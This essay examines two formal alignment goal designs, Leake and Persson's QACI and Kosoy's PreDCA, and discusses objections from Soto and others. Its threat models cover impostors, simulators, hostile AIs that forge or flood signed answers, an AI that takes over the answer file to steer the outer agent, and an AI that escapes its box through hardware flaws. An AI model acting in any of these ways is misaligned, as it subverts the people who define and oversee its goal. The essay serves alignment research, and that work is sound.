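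Excluding simulations of the universe might be an advantage when the goal is to identify one person. The designers could choose a computation limit that allows a direct model of the researcher's brain but leaves too little time to simulate the history of Earth. To set it, they would have to know how much time the brain model needs. At the earlier estimates of 10^15 to 10^22 operations per second, modeling an hour of recording takes between 3.6 × 10^18 and 3.6 × 10^25 steps. A limit high enough to guarantee that the model is included could give attackers ten million times as many steps as the model needs. A lower limit might exclude the model, so that the programs selected would only resemble her.

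### Letting the deliberators choose the prior

The 2012 suggestion to ask the simulated person which prior to use would leave this difficult choice to someone with centuries to study it. One participant replied that it wasn't even clear what the prior should assign probabilities to, or whether probabilities were the right tool.

The suggestion is circular when used to choose H, because an impostor may be the one answering. Suppose the designers require that the recommended prior, applied to the same scan, select the person who recommended it. An honest researcher might pass this test, but an impostor certainly could too, by recommending a prior that favours impostors. Repeating the procedure would give the same result each time in either case, so a stable result is not evidence of honesty.

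The circularity is less severe for the outer agent's own beliefs about the world. The designers could use strict cut-offs to identify the researcher, then let her recommend a broader prior for the agent that had played no part in selecting her. Someone in the 2012 discussion worried that an agent relying on a universal prior might conclude that it lives in a simulation whose creators have perverse motives, so a better prior could also protect against this kind of attack.

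But the agent needs some beliefs before it can work out what she would recommend. If its first prior convinces it that simulators control its world, it may conclude that they also control what happens if it follows her advice. The designers would have to choose that first prior themselves, without the centuries of thought they had hoped to use.

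## Two designs that build safeguards into the definition of the goal

A team that writes out a whole goal computation has to choose a prior, an output format and a rule for combining answers, and a weakness in one can undo the protection another provides. Two designs are detailed enough to show this. One is the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), by Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal. The other is Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, from which Leake took several ideas.

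### The same week with a different question

QACI identifies the deliberator by pointing to a real person during a real week, without needing a brain scan. It uses what she would have written if one file on her computer had been different.

Suppose the researcher uses her laptop to generate a one-gigabyte file of random data, which Leake calls the question, and opens it. Nobody in the physical world puts a question in the file, so it will almost certainly look like noise, in which case she does nothing more. If it contained a readable question, she would spend the week on an answer and save it in an agreed format.

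Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn this arrangement into a goal in six steps:

1. Consider every universe that a universal quantum Turing machine can run, giving more weight to simple starting states.
2. In each universe, look for a large body of data that the team saved before generating the question, then for the question, then for more data that the team saved before launching the AI. The saved data could include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code.
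3. Replace the question with a text such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the same length.
4. Let the altered world run forward and look for the researcher's answer.
5. Read the answer as a formula. Keep it if it yields a function that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1.
6. Combine the functions from all the places where the search succeeded, and have the AI choose an action that it expects to score highly.

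The AI acts only once. Leake expects this action, which might be a single Linux command, to build and launch a better AI.

Two features protect the researcher from the AI. The question is a fixed text, so the AI can't choose one that would manipulate her. Her week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't tamper with her. The AI could still do harm by means other than its chosen action, such as exploiting a hardware flaw, so Leake adds that it needs a very secure box.

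A week isn't long for a question about everything people value, so the researcher can answer with a formula that sends a further question, containing her notes, to another version of herself. That version reads the notes at the start of the same week and continues the work. She can arrange these calls in long chains or branching networks, so that later versions notice if an earlier one failed to answer. Some readers doubted that she would get far remembering only her notes each time. Others thought a gigabyte of notes was plenty, since it holds about a billion characters.

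Her formula can also refer to quantities that nobody could compute, which gives her a mathematical oracle. She is therefore at least as powerful as the researcher with the unbounded computer T and is exposed to the same nested searches, which QACI's other protections don't prevent.

### What it costs to find a file

The question is a file stored on the laptop as a pattern of electric charge, and the definition has to locate that file in a mathematical description of a whole universe. It does this with pairs of programs, f and g. Program f separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and program g puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Each pair must work for every file of that length, which rules out a program that ignores the world and prints a stored copy of the question.

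Simple pairs get more weight. Leake and Persson suggest measuring the simplicity of an object x by

K⁻(x) ∝ Σ 1 / (2^|i| × (n + 1))²,

where the sum covers every program i and number of steps n for which a universal machine running i has x on its tape after n steps, and |i| is the program's length in bits.

Adding one bit to the program divides a term by four, and so does doubling n + 1. A term therefore carries a penalty of 2|i| + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For a 100-bit program that produces x at step 1,023, this is 200 bits for length and 20 for time. If the program then halts and leaves x on the tape, all the later steps count too. The terms add up to about 1/1,024 of what the program would contribute if only its length were penalized, so the time penalty falls to about 10 bits, and the formula behaves like Schmidhuber's original speed prior.

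The formula penalises the time it takes to write out f and g, including any precomputation of the kind that Christiano used against the early draft of BoMAI. The definition separately penalises the time it takes to run them, by dividing a location's weight by the total number of steps they need. Without this division, f could contain a short program that simulates a civilisation whose inhabitants made up the file. However, 10^30 steps lower the weight by only about 100 bits. Each bit of program length lowers it by two bits, so a hostile pair that is 50 bits shorter than the honest one can make up for that many steps.

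The universe's running time also affects the weight of its states, with a state reached at step n weighted roughly in proportion to 1/(n + 1)². If our universe took 10^120 steps to reach the researcher, the penalty would be about 797 bits, twice as much as under the simpler speed prior. It would be far larger without a quantum machine. Leake rejected a penalty that grows in proportion to time because it would make every late moment in any universe practically nonexistent.

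Another term in the definition guards against a g that inserts a question by building a completely different world around it. This term gives the pair more weight the more history the altered world shares with the original. *QACI the problem of blob location* points out that if a quantum event produced the random file, the altered world may already exist as a branch of the same history in which the file came out differently.

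The comparison averages over random replacement files, though, and hardly any of those are readable. A g that behaved properly with noise but strangely with real questions would therefore keep nearly all of its similarity score, although the extra code needed for its special treatment of readable files would lower its weight.

### Signatures that anyone can make

Once the definition has replaced the question, it has to recognise the researcher's answer. If any string could count, the search would simply return whichever strings are easiest to find. A valid answer therefore begins with a signature:

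Sign(π, q′) = hash(π followed by q′), followed by π,

where π is the content of the answer and q′ is the replacement question. One reader called this a very unorthodox choice and could see no purpose in it. Its purpose is to rule out accidental matches. A signature is far too long to turn up by chance and too irregular for a short program to contain, so f should have to read it from the world.

Some copies of the definition give the length of a signature as 231 bits because they have lost a superscript. The intended length must be 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes, because Leake and Persson remark that if this length weren't enough, no manageable larger size would be either. That remark would make no sense for 231 bits. In a one-gigabyte file, the signature leaves about 730 megabytes for the answer.

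The hash has to meet three requirements. The AI must not have enough computing power to compute it by any method, but the team must have enough. Computing it must take more time than is available to the correct versions of f and g. And different inputs should rarely produce the same output. Leake and Persson suggest pairing a hash that needs a quantum computer with an AI that has only classical computers.

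The second requirement is hard to meet because the running-time penalty grows so slowly. An f could decode an empty stretch of memory into a short hostile formula and compute the signature for it. If the hash takes 10^18 steps, computing it adds at most 60 bits to f's penalty. It may add almost nothing, since an f that copies out the rest of a universe already takes an enormous number of steps. The quantum version could impose a much larger penalty, up to 1,000 bits if a classical program needed 2^1,000 steps to forge a signature this way. Leake and Persson hope eventually to define the hash in a way that formally checks that none of f, g or the AI is computing it.

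Even a perfect hash wouldn't show who wrote an answer. An ordinary digital signature identifies the signer because only the signer has the secret key. Here, anyone who knows the question and has the right hardware can sign any answer. Including the question in the hash prevents an old answer from passing as the answer to a new question, but a forger can read the new question too. The signature therefore protects against accidents and some hostile versions of f, but not against a capable adversary in the world that f reads.

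### Keeping the earliest match

A later AI is one such adversary. It could fill everything within its reach with signed answers, so that the search would find its copies instead of the researcher's. To prevent this, the definition keeps only the matches with the highest weight in time for each pair f and g. These are normally the earliest matches, and the researcher should answer within a week.

This works well against copies in the same format. If the honest f reads a particular part of a laptop's memory, her answer comes first and the later copies don't count. But the rule applies to each pair separately, so an AI could write its answers in a much more conspicuous format, such as the arrangement of a galaxy's brightest stars. A different and perhaps shorter f would read that format, and the earliest match for that f would be the AI's answer.

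The weight of such a match falls with the square of the time since the question, so a forgery after a century loses about 25 bits compared with an answer after one week, and a forgery after a billion years loses about 71. But an f 36 bits shorter would make up for a delay of a billion years.

The design also helps by having all the searches share a piece of background information, which might describe how to read the laptop's memory, and penalising its complexity only once. After finding the question this way, the honest f needs only a date and a memory range to find the answer. The galactic format's penalty is not reduced in this way. Leake considered sharing the saved data too but decided against it because the programs could then return the data without finding it in the world.

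The question must come before the second body of saved data, and so before the AI's launch, but the final definition only requires the answer to come after the altered question. If a hostile superintelligence is launched during the researcher's week, it can sign an answer before she does. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.

Longer deliberations increase the risk. If one altered week in 100,000 contained such a launch, a deliberation of a million calls would include about ten. One reader described how an AI with a pointless goal might realise that it is inside one of these weeks, take over the answer file, and tell the outer agent to pursue the same goal. Leake suggested asking a thousand versions of the person slightly different questions and comparing the answers, but admitted that this probably wouldn't help, because the AI could manipulate the people who read its answer.

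Each new search for the question could find the wrong file, so the definition locates the question once and passes that location to every later call. It still has to search for a new answer for each call.

### What happens to answers that fail

The definition discards any answer that doesn't evaluate to a scoring function. If the researcher has an accident or types nonsense, the search moves on to the next candidate. The design also limits scores to a fixed range, as did the earlier version in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. A hijacker can satisfy both rules by writing a valid formula.

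Discarding answers can even help the hijacker. At each place where the definition finds the question, it scales the weights of the surviving answers so that they add up to 1. Leake wanted this scaling because a complicated deliberation may produce an answer that is hard to find, and that shouldn't count against the world that contains it. Suppose honest answers have 99.9% of the weight at some location and hostile ones have 0.1%. If the honest answers all contain the same syntax error, the hostile ones end up with 100%. The team could reduce this risk by having the researcher practise the format and by choosing a formal language that tolerates small mistakes.

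### Averaging out noise and bargaining with enemies

Leake distinguishes naive mislocations, where the search picks out something random, from adversarial ones, where somebody has arranged for the search to succeed in the wrong place. Averaging the scores should deal with naive mislocations, since random functions don't consistently favour any action.

Because the functions are averaged, adversarial ones can decide close choices even if they make up only a small share. Leake expects the adversaries to be mostly alien superintelligences and AIs from Earth, including some that QACI itself might produce.

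The alternative to averaging is Rose bargaining, a method by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Leake and Persson hope it would make threats between scoring functions harder, especially threats against the honest ones. A hijacked function might, for example, favour something horrible only because the others would give up a great deal to avoid it. A rule that didn't reward such a preference would remove the reason to adopt it. But the hijackers would still get a share of the gains, as they would in Nash bargaining. The published definition marks both averaging and Rose as possibilities without choosing between them. Leake has also considered giving extreme scores less weight, or giving each function a limited number of votes to spread over the actions.

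### Faked worlds

None of these parts directly excludes simulators who reproduce the researcher's whole week. They would generate the same saved data, question and laptop, and take over only when the answer was due. One reader objected that in a large enough multiverse, aliens would be faking the scenario for every possible set of personal data. Leake, who wasn't confident of having an answer, suggested tying the researcher's reply to a unique random key, but simulators who copied everything on her laptop would copy the key too.

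Leake also worries that aliens in a quantum universe could produce any file by brute force. If they generate a gigabyte of quantum-random data, every possible file of that size appears in some branch of their universe. Only one branch in 2^(8 × 10^9) contains the researcher's question, but if her own file also came from a quantum source, it is just as rare across the branches of our universe. The file's length then gives our universe no advantage over theirs. Leake has asked for help from someone who understands the physics better.

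One possible defence is to replace the saved data with a connection to the whole internet. The AI would treat the internet as a fixed mathematical object and look up whatever it needed, so simulators would have to be ready to fake any page it might request. Leake thought security problems probably made this unworkable.

Another idea is to have the answer score whole worlds instead of actions. An AI might then disregard the possibility of a hijacked simulation if it recognised that it would have little influence over the future in that case. Leake and Persson doubted that this would help much. Leake mainly hopes that the deliberators will discover a decision theory that makes such attacks harmless, but an attacker who had already replaced the deliberators would have no reason to look for one.

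The researcher may also lose her composure when a readable question appears, because she would then know that she exists only in the definition of an AI's goal. Leake replies that some people understand the situation well enough to carry on with the task, and that the team could choose one of them.

Even with a perfect definition, the scheme needs an AI that can make good guesses about it. One commenter thought the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, and preferred a design whose abilities people could increase gradually. Building an AI that pursues a given formula is a separate problem, which Leake left out of the published work because a solution could be dangerous.

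Much of the definition was still provisional when Leake and Persson published it. They specified what the hash should do but didn't supply one, and Leake had little confidence in the details of the physics. As of March 2026, Leake's forum profile still listed the role of head of research at Orthogonal, working on the theory of agents. That is weak evidence that the wider programme continues, but it doesn't show whether anyone has repaired these parts of QACI.

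### PreDCA: inferring a goal from behaviour

PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, and Kosoy later renamed it physicalist superimitation. The AI works out which researcher launched it, infers the goal that best explains what she did before it existed, and pursues that goal. Because the AI doesn't ask her a question, there is no answer for anyone to forge, and there are no deliberators to run a nested search. The design also loses the centuries of extra thought, so it depends on the inferred goal including a wish to let people go on learning about ethics.

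The AI first has to identify the programs that are running in its universe, including people's minds. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind the design, a program is running, roughly, if the physical world would go differently when the program gave a different output. A *precursor* is any sufficiently capable agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. The researcher who pressed the button qualifies, but so might a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, or aliens who could have invaded Earth. The classification step has to identify the researcher among the precursors.

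To infer an agent's goal, the AI gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / p(U),

where K(U) is the length of U's shortest description and p(U) is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by U as the agent did. A 20-bit goal that only one policy in 2^50 would serve as well gets a weight of 2^30. A 60-bit goal that fits slightly better, with one policy in 2^55, gets only 2^(−5). The formula therefore prefers simple explanations and treats small departures from them as mistakes.

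One reader worried that it could still choose an absurd goal. Suppose the researcher's brain takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and she has made 2,000,000 yes-or-no choices. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, then for the goal "do exactly what this brain would do", p is 2^(−2,000,000) and the weight is 2^1,000,000. A sensible 10,000-bit goal that explains most of her behaviour could easily get less. Assuming that simple policies are more likely fixes this, because her own policy then has a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000,000), which removes the absurd goal's advantage.

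### Discarding hypotheses that contain a simulator

A hostile simulator attacks PreDCA through the AI's beliefs about its origins. If the AI thinks its universe is a simulation in some simpler universe, it would count whoever runs the simulation as a precursor, because they could have prevented the AI from existing. The AI might then mistake the simulator for its user and serve the simulator's goal.

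Kosoy's defence relies on how quickly an agent and the AI can affect each other. The researcher is in the same room as the AI and can respond within moments. A simulator has to match everything the AI observes, so it has to compute how the AI and the researcher respond to each other. Kosoy argues that the simulator therefore can't make their interaction slower than it would be in reality.

In an early version of PreDCA, the AI would have compared precursors with a model of human psychology and selected one that looked human. Martín Soto, who wrote a critique of the design, doubted that this would help much, because the model would need to be extremely precise to exclude every possible attacker. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary. Instead, any agent that interacts with the AI quickly enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis without exactly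 one user.

Suppose the limit is one second and the researcher responds in half a second. If a simulator responds in a fifth of a second, the hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it, so being faster doesn't help the simulator. In QACI, by contrast, a hijacked location keeps its weight and contributes to the final score. However, the strict rule against two users could also make the AI discard the true hypothesis if a second person stood too close at the launch. A version for groups would need a different rule.

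Soto suggested that a simulator could delay the researcher's responses by making tiny changes to the simulated world's physics wherever the AI was still uncertain about it. Kosoy answered that if the responses took only slightly longer, the researcher would still be within the limit. She was more concerned about a simulation that included only a rough imitation of the researcher. If the imitation were too crude to count as an agent, the simulator would be the only user left. She thought the theory might need a definition of a coarse-grained agent to cover this case. However, any imitation good enough to match the AI's observations might have to be an agent with similar goals, and then the problem wouldn't arise. Settling this would require more mathematics.

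### Soto's other objections

The test for which programs are running also drew criticism from Soto, who argued that it could count a program that was not running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a formal system and another searches for a proof that the system has none. At most one can succeed if the proofs are sound, so their outputs are logically connected. If only the first were running, a different output for the second would still imply a different physical world, so the test would count both as running.

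Soto extended the objection to people. In his example, a simulated man in a room gets an electric shock if a search finds a contradiction, and the simulation outputs only whether he screamed. The search alone gives the same one-bit result, so it might seem to contain a man too. Kosoy replied that a real simulation of the man would involve many other outputs, such as everything he did while waiting. Soto accepted that the plain search contains no information about those outputs, so the test would not find the man there.

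His complaint about what the AI could value seems more serious. At the time, the theory let the AI assign positive value to a computation being run, but not negative value, so it couldn't represent the researcher's wish that a suffering mind not exist. Soto thought that a quick patch would spoil the theory and that a proper fix would take a breakthrough.

Soto's main worry was that PreDCA had only moved the dangerous search in AI design rather than removing it. The AI still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and he doubted that any human-made procedure could remove every hostile one. Kosoy answered that she wanted a learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee about its performance, and didn't intend to remove hostile hypotheses case by case. She compared this to cryptography, where one proof can cover every possible attack as long as its assumptions hold. Soto agreed that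 the variety of attacks didn't make a defence impossible.

Another participant pointed out that a real AI would also have to search for good plans, using shortcuts that might produce a malign subprocess. Soto agreed and thought the design might have missed a hard part of the problem. Kosoy's answer depended on having a learning theory with suitable guarantees by the time anyone built the system. The participant objected that PreDCA then assumes a solution to this problem instead of providing one. That seems a fair description of PreDCA, which is an unfinished research programme, and it means that the defence against simulators protects only an AI that is already safe from its own search methods.

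Soto also worried that the AI would lock in the peculiarities of one person or one period. Kosoy didn't consider this a meaningful problem, since someone who cares about humanity's long-term flourishing already has that preference for the AI to find. Leake agrees that people should want to lock in their deepest values, but had doubts about inferring them, because it seemed hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the part of a person's mind that anyone would want an AI to follow. QACI therefore looks for files, which are much easier to define than agents, and leaves it to the researcher to say what she wants.

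The current version of Kosoy's approach appears to be computational superimitation, or COSI. She hopes people will eventually build a superintelligence based on it, but only after much more theoretical work and after tests on small models whose inner workings researchers can examine. She also wants them to wait for stronger evidence unless another project that refuses to pause is about to produce an unsafe superintelligence. She supports a worldwide moratorium that would apply to her own group, but won't commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she expects never to come.
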